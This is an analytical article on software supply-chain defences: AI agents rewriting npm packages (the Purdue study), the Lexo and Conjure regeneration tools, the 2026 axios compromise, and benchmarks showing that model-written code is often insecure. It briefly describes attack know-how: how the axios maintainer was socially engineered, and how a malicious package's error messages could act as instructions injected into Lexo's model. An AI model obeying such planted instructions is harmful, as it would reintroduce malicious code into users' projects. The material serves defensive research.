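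The module is safest when it uses OpenSSL, which specialists have examined for decades. If it can't find OpenSSL, it switches to its own Python version, which the documentation calls "intentionally simple and educational". The functions and their outputs stay the same, so a program could move to a new server and start using the weaker version without anyone noticing. The module records which version is active, and a program that protects real secrets should check this and refuse to start if it is the Python one.

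zerodep's *AES API Reference* credits the Python version to code that Bo Zhu published in 2012. The module therefore contains an outsider's code and usually relies on OpenSSL, which is also outside code, but neither appears in the count of zero dependencies. PyCryptodome has its own compiled versions of the ciphers and doesn't use OpenSSL. Someone who switches to zerodep's default version is thus mostly exchanging one compiled encryption library for another that Python already needs. This removes a publisher and leaves the difficult arithmetic to experts, which is a better reason to use the module than the fact that a language model could rewrite AES.

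## The Purdue experiment: replacing only the functions a project uses

A zerodep module is meant to cover what most users of a package might want, but a single project usually needs much less. Singla and Davis, at Purdue University, had a coding agent write replacements that cover only the functions one project calls, and then ran that project's own tests. They call this use-case-oriented regeneration, or use-specific replacement. Singla's longer account, *Rethinking Software Supply Chains in the Age of Generative Systems* (2026), gives the results for each project.

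### Matching a package for one project

Suppose a program uses lodash, a collection of JavaScript helper functions, only to sort lists and remove duplicates. Replacing lodash in this program means writing two functions instead of about 300, and those two only have to work on the kinds of list the program gives them.

Singla puts this formally. A replacement is correct for a project if

B(R, D, i) = B(R, D′, i) for every i in I_R.

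Here R is the project, D is the original package and D′ is the replacement. I_R is the set of inputs that the project's tests, builds and other checks supply. B is the project's observable behavior on input i with a given package. The project has to behave the same way with D′ as with D on every input in I_R.

This makes the task small and easy to check, but I_R contains only inputs that someone thought to test. Attackers can send a web server any input, so a replacement can satisfy the formula and still mishandle a hostile request. The set also goes out of date, because new features may call the replacement in ways that no earlier test covered.

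The agent was Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had the project, the project's tests and the package's source code. It first found every place the project's own code imported the package and ran the tests to see which passed. It then wrote local code for the functions in use and pointed the imports at that code. Finally, it reran the tests and used any errors to correct its work. Its instructions were to keep its changes small and not to recreate the package broadly.

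The agent could read the original source, so its work was often closer to cutting a package down than to writing one from scratch. Having the source probably helped it a good deal, but an agent working from a compromised release could also copy the malicious code.

### Why 99.8% and 92% describe the same result

The study covers nine JavaScript packages, with 20 projects for each. The projects had to build cleanly and pass their own tests beforehand, and Singla favoured those that made limited use of the package. The results therefore show what one agent with one fixed prompt can do in fairly good conditions.

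The projects passed 64,634 checks before the replacements and 64,477 of those same checks (99.8%) afterwards. In 166 of the 180 cases (92%), every check that had passed before still passed.

Both percentages come from the same 157 failed checks in 14 projects. The higher one gives every check equal weight, so projects with many tests dominate it. The project eslint-stylistic alone has 18,285 checks, more than a quarter of the total, while 23 of the 180 cases have fewer than ten. The client library shortcut-client-js failed three of its six checks, which hardly affects the overall figure. If each case counted equally, the average would be 99.2%. The lower percentage counts a case as a failure if even one check failed. It is more useful to a developer converting one project who wants to know how likely the tests are to pass without further work.

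The table gives Singla's results by package. Exports are the functions and other items that a package makes available to other code.

| Package | What it does | Cases with no new failures | Exports used, on average | Replacement code that the tests ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoid | makes random IDs | 20 of 20 | 1.4 of 5 | 85.7% |
| zod | checks data | 20 of 20 | 4.1 of 236 | 28.5% |
| change-case | converts names between styles | 19 of 20 | 0.4 of 14 | 92.5% |
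| chalk | colours terminal text | 19 of 20 | 5.0 of 64 | 35.3% |
| axios | sends web requests | 18 of 20 | 6.4 of 33 | 54.0% |
| express | runs web servers | 18 of 20 | 3.2 of 11 | 44.1% |
| postcss | processes style sheets | 18 of 20 | 1.0 of 25 | 72.6% |
| semver | compares version numbers | 18 of 20 | 9.8 of 45 | 25.5% |
| lodash | general helper functions | 16 of 20 | 19.4 of 306 | 40.8% |

Singla and Davis report that the exported interface shrank by 93%. This mostly measures how little of each package the projects had been using, since Singla counts the exports that appear in a project's code and treats the rest as removed. lodash and zod raise the average because they have nearly three-quarters of all the exports. If the nine packages are weighted equally, the reduction is about 87%. The count also misses some uses. Every project in the change-case sample imported the package, yet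 the average number of used exports counted per project is below one.

The replacement code was also smaller. The average replacement for axios was 15 kilobytes, which a person can read in an afternoon, compared with about two megabytes for the package.

The headline figures call for caution because the projects' tests ran only about half of the new code on average across the nine packages (last column). For zod, which has a perfect score, they ran less than a third. zod checks whether incoming data has the right form, so an error in the untested code could let bad data through, as happened with zerodep's validate module.

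The agent could also read these tests and correct its code until they passed, so the 99.8% is more comparable to zerodep's perfect scores on its own tests than to its uneven results on outside tests.

Singla also ran 16,015 further checks aimed at the functions each project used, and the replacements passed all but 33. These checks do not appear among the materials the agent received, so they may be a more independent test. They still missed some faults, because every replacement for change-case passed them even though one of those replacements broke 37 checks in its project's own test suite.

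### lodash, nanoid and the failures

lodash caused trouble in four projects and nanoid in none. One likely reason is that the projects used far more of lodash, about 19 functions each, compared with one or two from nanoid. That makes roughly 390 uses of lodash functions across its 20 projects and 28 for nanoid. With four failing projects, lodash had about one failure per hundred functions. At that rate nanoid would most likely have had none either, so the results don't show that nanoid's functions are easier to replace one by one.

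lodash's functions do have more unusual cases, though. Its function for copying an object, for example, has to cope with objects that contain themselves and with several special kinds of data. In moleculer, a framework for building network services, the replacement copied ordinary objects correctly but not all of these.

Singla and Davis group such errors as mismatches in unusual cases. Another involved semver, which normally excludes test releases such as 2.0.0-beta from a range of acceptable versions unless the range mentions one. Its replacement in the web framework fastify compared some of these versions simply as numbers and gave a different answer.

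Other replacements failed because JavaScript code can check whether an object is an instance of a particular class. Code that still checks for the original class will reject an object from the replacement, even if its contents are right.

The remaining failures involved packages that were closely tied to a framework or testing tool. Express, for example, recognises an error handler by its number of arguments, and a replacement has to follow the same convention. In twilio-node, a library for sending text messages and making calls, a test intercepted requests from axios. The replacement sent its requests by a different route, so the test did not intercept them, though the replacement may have worked outside the test.

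Singla and Davis name zod as an example of a class identity failure, but their results show no failures for zod. Singla's list of failed cases also contradicts the results. It includes the adcp project, where a library with its own copy of zod supposedly rejected objects from the replacement, but the results show that adcp passed all 1,925 of its checks.

Six of the 13 projects on the list passed every check, and the list omits seven of the 14 projects that did not. The entries that match the results explain only 13 of the 157 failed checks. The list doesn't explain the 92 failures in the project called documentation, which failed nearly half of its checks. The list may come from an earlier round of attempts. The three kinds of failure are all plausible, but the study can't establish how common each one is.

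### A random ID in about ten lines

nanoid makes short random IDs, for database records or web addresses, for example. WebC, a tool for building web pages from components, used only its default function. The agent replaced the package with about ten lines of code, and all 378 of WebC's checks still passed.

The code gets 21 random bytes from the system's cryptographic generator and turns each byte into one of 64 symbols: the capital and lower-case letters, the ten digits, a hyphen and an underscore. Since 64 is 2⁶, each symbol carries 6 bits of randomness, so an ID carries 21 × 6 = 126 bits, which allows about 8.5 × 10³⁷ different IDs. Someone guessing a trillion IDs a second would need, on average, more than a billion billion years to find a particular one.

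A byte can take 256 values, so the code has to reduce it to a number from 0 to 63. It does this by masking, which means keeping only the lowest six bits. The result is the remainder after dividing by 64:

s = b mod 64,

where b is the byte and s is the symbol's position in the alphabet. Because 256 = 4 × 64, exactly four byte values lead to each symbol. Every symbol therefore has a probability of 4/256, or 1/64.

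This works only because 64 divides 256. If a developer removes the hyphen and underscore, leaving 62 symbols, and takes each byte's remainder after dividing by 62, some symbols become more likely than others. Since 256 = 4 × 62 + 8, five byte values map to each of the first eight symbols and four to each of the rest, which makes each of the first eight 25% more likely than each of the others. The usual remedy is to discard any byte from 248 to 255 and draw another.

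That bias is mild, and the IDs would still be very hard to guess. A weak source of randomness is much more serious. JavaScript's simpler function, Math.random, is fine for games but not for generating secrets. In common JavaScript engines, someone who sees enough of its output can work out the generator's internal state and predict later output. If a website used IDs made with Math.random in its password-reset links, an attacker might be able to predict another user's link.

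A typical test of an ID generator checks that the ID has 21 characters, that they all come from the allowed set, and that two calls give different results. The version with 62 symbols and a version that uses Math.random both pass all three checks.

A more careful tester could find the bias by counting how often each symbol appears. In 1,000 IDs from the 62-symbol version, each favoured symbol should appear about 410 times and each of the others about 328 times. But counting wouldn't reveal the use of Math.random, because its output is spread evenly.

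The formula also has limited use here. Two correct generators will give different IDs, so a test can't require the outputs to match. The tester could feed both versions the same fixed bytes, which would reveal a wrong alphabet or mask. But the fixed bytes would replace the random source and leave it untested, so somebody has to read the code to see where the bytes come from.

The agent got both right. It kept the cryptographic generator, the mask and even the unusual order of nanoid's alphabet, all of which it could see in the package's source. The ten-line replacement is also easy to review if the reviewer knows what to look for.

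### What dropping axios would have prevented

The security argument for use-specific replacement is that a project no longer has to trust the package's future releases. This can be checked against axios, which attackers compromised on March 31, 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) confirmed the compromise the next day.

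About two weeks earlier, the attackers had contacted axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, posing as the founder of a real company. They invited him to a convincing Slack workspace, with company branding and what were probably fake staff profiles, and then to a video meeting with several people. During the meeting, he saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he took to be the missing update, which gave the attackers control of his machine and his npm login. Solar Designer (2026), in *Re*, copied Saayman's account of these events to a security mailing list.

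Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* compared axios 1.14.1 with the previous release and found all 85 source files identical. The attackers had added only one line, which listed a package called plain-crypto-js as a dependency. That package ran a script during installation that put a backdoor on Windows, macOS or Linux. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), of Google, attribute the attack to a North Korean group motivated mainly by money.

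Version 1.14.1 appeared at 00:21 UTC, and a malicious update to an older series followed about 40 minutes later. Users quickly noticed and posted warnings, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another axios developer raised the alarm at 01:38 and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

*North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack* (2026), from the news site Axios, which has no connection with the axios package, reports figures from Wiz. Wiz estimates that about 80% of cloud and code environments contain the package, and it had seen the malicious versions in roughly 3% of the environments it scanned.

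In the Purdue study, 18 of the 20 projects that used axios passed all their checks without it. If one of them had removed axios completely before March 31, npm would not have needed to fetch either malicious package for it. The project would also have stopped depending on the packages axios needs (about 20 on average in Singla's sample), except any it needed for other reasons.

Most of the 18 projects would have escaped this attack anyway. Based on Wiz's figures, about one in 27 environments with axios received a malicious version. At that rate, the expected number among 18 typical environments is less than one. This estimate is rough because an environment can contain many projects.

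A more serious problem is that the study did not require projects to remove axios completely. A replacement counted as a success if the project's own running code no longer imported the package. The agent left axios installed if the project's tests or tools still needed it. For example, a project that fakes axios's responses in its tests may need the real package on every developer's computer. Leaving axios installed would still have exposed the project to the malware, which ran at installation.

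axios can also return through other packages. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on it. A developer who wants protection from the next compromise should therefore look for axios in the project's lock file, which includes transitive dependencies, and not just in the source code. The study measured imports, so it doesn't establish how many of the 18 projects would have passed that check.

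At OpenAI, as at LiteLLM, the malware came in through a build pipeline. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated workflow downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications, including ChatGPT. Anyone with that certificate could make malware look like OpenAI's own software.

OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran. It replaced the certificate anyway and required Mac users to update their applications. It blamed the incident on a movable version label in the workflow and the lack of a minimum age for new packages. Rewriting the code that makes web requests in the ChatGPT application would not have fixed either problem.

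Dropping axios may do more good in a library than in a finished program. Like the packages that depended on LiteLLM, a library that accepts new versions of axios can pass a malicious one on to its users. Removing axios from the library protects all of them from receiving a malicious version through it. Judging by their names, about two-thirds of the 18 projects are client libraries for particular services, such as Contentful and Mailgun.

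In exchange, projects that replace axios have to maintain their own web client. Node.js's built-in function for sending requests handles encryption, but developers still have to make other security decisions. For example, when a server redirects a request to a different site, the client should not send the user's access key along with it. A project's tests may well not cover this case, and on average they ran only 54% of the code that replaced axios.

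### Keeping the replacement up to date

As with any in-house replacement, someone has to notice each fix to the original package, decide whether it matters, and change the local code. Singla and Davis call for an explicit routine for this, because users of a popular package benefit from more than its security fixes. Over the years, its developers also clarify how it should behave in unusual cases and add tests and examples, but the replacement reflects only what they knew when the agent read the source.

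Suppose axios's developers fix a flaw in how it handles redirects. A project whose replacement never follows redirects can ignore the fix. If the agent reproduced the faulty code, the project needs the same fix. The agent may also have written its own, simpler version with a different flaw in how it handles redirects, and the axios announcement may be the first sign of that flaw.

To tell these cases apart, maintainers need to know where their code came from, so Singla and Davis want projects to record each replacement's origin. A useful record would list the package and version the agent read, the functions it reproduced and those it left out, the model, the prompt and the tests. It would take a few lines at the top of the file. He and colleagues looked for version numbers in vendored libraries and found that people who copy code by hand seldom record even the version.

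Updating by running the agent again on the fixed version of the package may produce quite different code, which a person has to review from the beginning. Giving the agent only the fix and asking it to make the same change in the in-house code should leave much less to review.

Singla divides the work involved in any such choice into obtaining the code, fitting it into the project, checking it, and maintaining it. Singla expects use-specific replacement to require more checking but possibly less maintenance. Less maintenance seems likely for nanoid's default function, which has little reason to change, but doubtful for a web client, which has to be updated as new attacks are discovered.

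Singla and Davis recommend the method for small, stable and well-tested uses of a package, with a person reviewing the result, but consider it riskier for security-sensitive code. By that standard nanoid is a borderline case, because it is small and stable but some programs rely on its IDs being impossible to guess.

As with zerodep's workflow, the replacement is best done on an isolated machine, because the agent installs the project's existing dependencies to run the tests. A developer removing axios in the early hours of March 31 could have installed the backdoor this way.

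## Lexo and Conjure: generating replacements automatically

The agent in the Purdue experiment read each package's source code while replacing it, so it could have copied malicious code along with the rest. Lexo avoids this by running the original package, recording what it returns, and having a language model write new code from that record. Conjure works from a written description of the function instead of the original package.

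### How Lexo works

*Lexo* (Lamprou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker controls the package and may have changed any of its code. It focuses on stealthy attacks, in which the package still does its job correctly while hidden code does something else, often only on certain machines or dates. Ordinary tests rarely catch these attacks because the package's outputs are all correct.

Lexo works on one function at a time. A language model reads the function's source code and proposes inputs, some ordinary and some unusual. Lexo runs the original function on them in an isolated environment and records each output, or the error message if the function fails. It also measures coverage, the share of the code that ran. If coverage is below 100%, the model proposes more inputs, for up to three rounds.

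Lexo then starts again with a model that never receives the source code. This model gets the recorded pairs of inputs and outputs, along with the package's name. It first describes an algorithm in plain language that would produce the pairs, and then writes the code. The new function f′ has to satisfy

f′(i) = o for every pair (i, o) in E,

where E is the set of recorded pairs. If it gets some of them wrong, the model sees which ones and revises the code, up to three times. Lexo then runs any tests that the package's developers wrote and reports an error unless the new code passes them all.

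Input-output pairs provide protection because they can express so little. A pair can record that f(3, 4) = 7, but not that the function also read a password file. Lexo also deletes comments that the first model writes beside its inputs, because a comment could describe the malicious behaviour to the second model.

This doesn't remove every link to the original package. The attacker controls what the package returns, including error messages, and the second model reads that output. An attacker who knew about Lexo might write an error message as an instruction to the model. Lamprou and colleagues did not test this, and it falls outside the attacks they consider, because the package's visible behaviour would have changed. The new functions are short, though, so a person can read them before using them.

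### The event-stream attack

event-stream is an npm package for handling data that arrives piece by piece. In 2018 a new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which stole account details from users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. The attacker had encrypted the harmful part, and it ran only inside Copay, on certain platforms, when the wallet was connected to the live Bitcoin network. Everywhere else, the package simply did its job.

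Lamprou and colleagues ran Lexo on a reconstruction of flatmap-stream. After three rounds it had 13 input-output pairs, which covered 74% of the code. The inputs did not trigger the theft, because the test environment did not look like the wallet the attack targeted. The code that never ran included the malicious code Lexo needed to leave out, so incomplete coverage helped here, although testers usually want high coverage. Lexo can't distinguish such malicious code from legitimate code that its inputs missed, so it may leave out both.

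The new version matched all 13 pairs and passed all five tests in event-stream's test suite. The researchers also read it and found nothing malicious. Using the model cost about $0.10. The paper gives a total time of a little over ten minutes, but the two stages it lists took 30 and 90 seconds, which add up to only two minutes.

The five tests are probably better evidence than the 13 pairs. In the pair printed in the paper, the input is a function that adds one to a number and the output is a stream object. Comparing two stream objects may show little about how they later handle data.

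The malicious code was in a transitive dependency, so running Lexo on event-stream alone would not have been enough. For this protection, a team would have to find and regenerate the packages at the bottom of its dependency tree, including many it had never heard of.

### Which packages Lexo could regenerate

For their security test, Lamprou and colleagues collected ten packages from public incidents, a research collection of malware, and examples they wrote themselves. One was ctx, a small Python package that an attacker had altered to send a machine's environment variables to a remote server. Lexo replaced the method responsible with one that does nothing. It did much the same with functions in two Ruby packages that downloaded and ran a script. The ten also include left-pad, which never contained malicious code, so it only tests whether Lexo can rebuild a package that its author might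 withdraw.

The researchers then tried Lexo on 147 harmless packages from npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry, using four different models.

| Model | Passed the pairs and the developers' tests | Passed the pairs only | Failed the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 15 | 129 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 14 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 43 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86 | 18 | 43 |

With GPT-5 mini, Lexo regenerated 86 packages and declined the other 61. All four models are now out of date, and a current one would probably regenerate more packages. None of the generated versions, including the incorrect ones, contained malicious code.

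The paper describes the 61 as packages that Lexo recognised as beyond its abilities. For 18 of them, however, the new code matched every recorded pair, and only the developers' tests revealed a problem. Those 18 are 17% of the 104 packages whose new code matched every pair. If packages without tests are similar, about one in six of the replacements that Lexo accepted for them would be faulty, with no warning from the process. The tests usually come from the same repository as the code, so after a suspected takeover a team should use a copy of the tests from before it.

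Many of the errors were in small functions that check what kind of value they receive, where the generated code missed unusual cases that experienced JavaScript developers know about. Lexo also did badly on complicated text processing, harder mathematics, and functions that work with other functions. For just-curry, which turns a function of several arguments into a chain of functions, the recorded examples used so many different functions that the second model had trouble finding the general rule.

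HARP, Lexo's predecessor, is better at text processing. *Supply-Chain Vulnerability Elimination via Active Learning and Regeneration* (Vasilakis, Benetopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. Like Lexo, HARP rebuilds a package from its behaviour, but it does so without a language model and builds the new version in a small language designed for text and streams. On HARP's own 17 test packages, HARP rebuilt 14 and Lexo rebuilt five. However, an expert has to design a new language for each kind of task. Brown University's *Automating Protections Against Software Supply-Chain Threats* explains that the group turned to language models because the earlier approach was hard to scale.

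Lamprou and colleagues also removed parts of Lexo to see which ones mattered. Without the plain-language algorithm, it regenerated 62 packages instead of 86. Hiding the package names did not change the total. Without the pairs, it still regenerated 27, probably because some of these popular packages were in the model's training data. Obscure packages could therefore be harder to regenerate than these results suggest.

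Regenerating a package took 31 minutes on average and cost less than $0.10, so a team could process a hundred packages for under $10, though having developers read the results would cost far more. Many of the packages are tiny, such as is-odd and is-even, and a developer can test whether a number is odd in a few characters without Lexo. Lexo's practical limit is around 150 lines of code.

### Asking a model to clean the source

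A simpler approach is to give a model the package's source code and ask it to remove anything malicious. Lamprou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on the same malicious packages. In simple cases it worked about as well as Lexo, because the model copied the legitimate code and left out the rest.

GPT-5 mini failed when the malicious code looked normal. In one of the researchers' own examples, a function that pads text with spaces also downloaded code from a web address and ran it. Many programs download things, and GPT-5 mini treated this as legitimate. The researchers also had another model rewrite malicious code to resemble careful work, with error handling and safety checks, and GPT-5 mini left it in place. Some packages contained the harmful part in a compiled file, which GPT-5 mini could not read.

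The comparison is a little unfair to cleaning because it used a small model with a single prompt. A stronger agent that could run the package and watch its network traffic might have caught some of these attacks. But any cleaner has to recognise the malicious code, and an attacker can test new disguises against the same model until one works. Lexo discards all the original code, so disguising it does not help.

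Cleaning preserves more of the original code. For example, left-pad prepares short runs of spaces in advance to save time. A model that copies the legitimate code can keep this feature, but Lexo tends to write a simpler version. The loss of speed is usually negligible. The slowest replacement took about 17% longer than the original, and 41 replacements were faster.

### What Lexo takes for granted

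Lexo's method works only if the harm lies in side effects, such as reading files or contacting a server, and not in what the function returns. Suppose an attacker changes a password checker so that it always accepts one secret word. If the recorded inputs include that word, the pair (secret word, accepted) goes into E, and the new code must accept the word to pass. Otherwise, the backdoor probably disappears. The search for high coverage makes the backdoor more likely to survive, because the first model reads the source and looks for inputs that reach every line.

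Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge that Lexo does not protect against harmful outputs that appear during recording. One of their test packages, string-compare, had a secret trigger word that gave access to the server's files. Lexo removed that access because it is a side effect rather than an output.

The package should also have no dependencies of its own, and its functions must be pure, meaning that they compute a result from their inputs and neither read nor change anything else. An optional check makes Lexo stop if a function reads the clock, opens a file, uses the network or returns another function.

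These conditions exclude all the AI packages in the incidents described earlier. LiteLLM and postmark-mcp exist to send requests over the network, torchtriton contained a compiler, and Ultralytics is built on PyTorch. axios would not qualify either. In an AI toolchain, Lexo could at most replace small helper packages at the bottom of the dependency tree. That still has some value, since flatmap-stream was a small helper package of this kind.

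### Conjure: from a description to a function

*Conjure* (2026), a preprint with no named author, presents a Python tool that uses a language model to write functions from a developer's specification. The specification gives the function's name, its inputs and output, a short description and a few examples. The tool never reads an original package, so it has no malicious source to copy. The model has nine billion parameters and can run on a good laptop.

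Before running the function, Conjure examines its structure and rejects it if it imports a module, opens a file, or runs text as code. Conjure then runs the function on the examples from the specification. If the function fails, Conjure returns the error to the model, which tries again, up to three attempts in total. Conjure stores and reuses any function that passes.

The paper's own example is edit distance, the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. The usual method fills in a table, where D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of word a and the first j letters of word b. It starts with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and then uses

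D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1) if aᵢ = bⱼ,

D(i, j) = 1 + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)} otherwise.

The model's version does this correctly in 15 lines, but a wrong version could also have met the specification. The specification gives two examples, a distance of 3 between "kitten" and "sitting" and a distance of 5 between an empty word and "hello". It also states that a word has distance zero from itself and that the order of the two words doesn't matter.

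A cruder function could compare the words position by position, count the mismatches and add the difference in length. It gives 3 and 5 for the two examples and satisfies both general rules. But it gives 3 for "abc" and "bc", although deleting one letter turns the first into the second.

On a benchmark of 100 specifications, the model's first attempt passed in 70.0% of cases, and 87.9% passed within three attempts (87 out of 99; the paper doesn't explain the missing one). Passing meant only that the function got the examples right. When the functions that had passed were run on 30 random inputs each, only 60% passed again. So only about half of the specifications (0.879 × 0.60 ≈ 0.53) led to a function that passed both kinds of test.

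According to *Conjure*, most of these failures involved cases such as empty lists, and a crash on an empty list at least makes the problem visible. That is true of crashes, but a function can also return a wrong value without an error. Wrong values were the most common reason for failing at the first attempt, at 45%. A larger model would make fewer mistakes. In a pilot with ten specifications, the smallest model solved two and the nine-billion-parameter model solved six.

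The ban on imports is a good idea because a reviewer can confirm it at a glance, and a function that cannot easily reach files or the network has fewer ways to do harm. *Conjure* overstates this protection by calling it provable. Python code can sometimes reach forbidden functions indirectly, which a list of banned names may miss. The ban also rules out some useful replacements, such as a Python equivalent of the ten-line nanoid replacement, which would need to import the system's random generator.

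### Where the 68% comes from

*Conjure* claims that its approach could prevent up to 68% of about 3,800 Python supply-chain incidents between 2023 and 2025, or roughly 2,580 incidents. About 2,500 of these are malicious packages, and *Conjure* counts them all as prevented on the grounds that a program with no dependencies contains no packages that could be malicious. The other 80 or so are vulnerabilities in legitimate packages. About 97% of the claimed benefit therefore depends on the program having no packages left.

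The same paper acknowledges that most applications would keep their web frameworks, database drivers and network libraries. A developer who replaced a few text functions but kept LiteLLM would have been just as exposed in March, and could still install a malicious package by mistyping the name of a remaining one. The abstract is somewhat more careful and refers to attacks on functionality that Conjure can replace, but the 68% still includes all the malicious packages.

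The paper's figures for vulnerabilities are much less impressive. Among the 50 PyPI packages with the most published vulnerabilities, it classes only five as fully replaceable, and they account for 1.6% of the vulnerabilities. If that share holds for all 1,300 or so vulnerabilities in the count, Conjure would remove about 21 of them, or 0.6% of the 3,800 incidents. It would also protect a project from malicious releases of packages the project had actually dropped. The paper doesn't estimate how many, so its data can't support any particular total for incidents prevented.

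*Conjure* also reports that five sample applications would go from 58 transitive dependencies to none. Two are built on the web frameworks Flask and FastAPI. The paper excludes complex frameworks from its scope, so those two applications would keep at least the framework and its dependencies.

The paper claims up to 20 times less code to audit, but the dependency sizes behind that claim must come from an assumed average of 1,200 lines per package. For each of the five applications, the number of lines in the dependencies is exactly 1,200 times the number of transitive packages. Real packages vary far too much in size for that to be a coincidence.

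The list of imports that Conjure could replace is even weaker evidence. The paper classes 11 of 21 imports in a sample Flask application as replaceable. Those it names include json, csv, base64, statistics and hashlib, which are all in Python's standard library. The only third-party package it names is slugify, which turns titles into text suitable for web addresses. In a second example, a URL shortener, every import in the paper's table is from the standard library.

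Replacing these modules removes no package from the project. It also replaces code used by millions of programs with code written by a small model and checked against a few examples. The strangest choice is hashlib, because the sample program uses it for SHA-256, a standard way of computing a file's fingerprint, and the paper lists SHA-256 among the functions too hard for the model to write reliably.

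### Trusting the tool and the model

Conjure is itself a third-party package. Its PyPI page shows that its developer uploaded it without Trusted Publishing. It also needs MLX, Apple's software for running models on Apple chips. Programs call the generated functions through Conjure, so it normally stays installed after the model has written them.

The project's installation instructions also contained a mistake that typosquatters could have exploited. The PyPI page for the first release gave the package's name as "conjure" instead of conjure-llm, so anyone who followed the instructions would have requested a different package. The second release corrected the name. piwheels' *conjure-llm* (2026) dates both releases to March 28, four days after the first attack on LiteLLM.

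Lexo's toolchain has a similar weakness. Lamprou and colleagues built it with DSPy, a third-party package for programming with language models. DSPy has used LiteLLM to contact the models. In either case, as with zerodep's workflow, a team can run the tool on an isolated machine and copy only the finished functions into its project.

Both systems also require trust in the model. *Conjure* describes this as exchanging many package maintainers for a single model file, and calls it a strict reduction in what the developer must trust. That is true only if the project no longer depends on any of those maintainers. If it keeps some packages, the developer must trust the model as well as the remaining maintainers. Checking the file's hash confirms that it is the published file, but not that the published model is harmless.

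*Conjure* acknowledges that a tampered model could write a function that passes every example and still fails on particular inputs. It argues that the worst result would be a wrong answer, because the function can't send data anywhere. But if the function decides whether a login token is valid, a wrong answer can let an attacker in.

The paper suggests having two independently trained models write the same function and comparing the results, which is differential testing without a reference library. This could expose tampering in one of the models if the test inputs happened to trigger its effects. It would be less useful for catching unintentional errors, since both models have probably learned from much of the same public code.

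One advantage for a developer of using a model instead of a package is that later tampering with the model doesn't change a function the developer has already saved, whereas a package's publisher can release new code at any time.

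## What model-written code adds: flaws, invented imports and unclear origin

Models write unsafe code even when nobody has tampered with them. In tests from the second half of 2026, the best coding agents produced working code about nine times out of ten, but more than half of that code had a security flaw. Models also recommend packages that don't exist and old versions of real packages with known vulnerabilities. A developer who writes replacements using only the standard library avoids most of these package errors, but none of the security flaws in the code itself.

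### Code that works but is not secure

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the vulnerable code from each project and asked an agent to write a replacement from a description that never mentioned security. Depending on the task, the missing code was a function or two, one or more whole files, or a large part of the program. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked, and a second set of tests attacked it.

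The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attacks in 25.1% of them. The other five did so in 16.4% to 24.7%.

In one task, the agent had to write a service that imports archives of YAML files. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote 207 lines of code and fixed a bug that its own tests had revealed in the handling of corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It used a YAML library's default settings, which attackers can exploit because they let an uploaded file control what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed every test.

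An earlier benchmark, SusVibes, works in a similar way. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 186 feature requests, which come from large Python projects. Each is for a feature that human programmers had once written with a vulnerability. One was for the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. An agent's version worked, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. An attacker could have timed the responses to find out which usernames existed.

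The security company Endor Labs now runs newer agents on SusVibes tasks. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives the results from September. The last row of the table shows the best-performing agent from the original study.

| Model and agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
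| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |

The scoring has changed, so the improvement since 2025 is approximate. Endor Labs leaves out tasks whose security tests it considers too strict, which probably raises the scores. It also gives no credit when an agent recalls the published fix from memory. Compagna reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) that counting recalled fixes would raise Fable 5.1's secure score to 41.3%.

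*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing whole programs. Its 392 tasks combine 28 descriptions of small web back ends, such as a forum or a calculator, with 14 web frameworks, and security experts wrote attacks for each back end. Of the 11 models tested in early 2025, the best produced working and secure programs in 35% of tasks, and the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. The true share of secure programs may be lower, because a program can resist these attacks and still have other security flaws.

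*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones generally write more secure code. On SusVibes, though, frontier agents still write working but insecure code in about four tasks out of ten.

The evidence on whether newer models write more secure code is mixed. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average security pass rate at 56% across more than 100 models over four years, with no change in that time. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions in each family. In every family, the newest version wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. This is better evidence on the effect of upgrading, because it compares models with their own predecessors. However, some of the newest closed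 models made memory and arithmetic errors that earlier versions had avoided.

### How much this tells us about small replacements

Both Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues chose places where human programmers had already made a security mistake, so the original human code would score zero on the security tests. Wu and colleagues also favoured large projects and complicated fixes. The results therefore don't show that three-quarters of all model-written code is vulnerable, or that models write less secure code than people do. They are also weak evidence about simple code, such as a function that sorts a list.

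The tasks resemble package replacement in one important way, since someone who rewrites the code can bring back a flaw that the original developers have since fixed.

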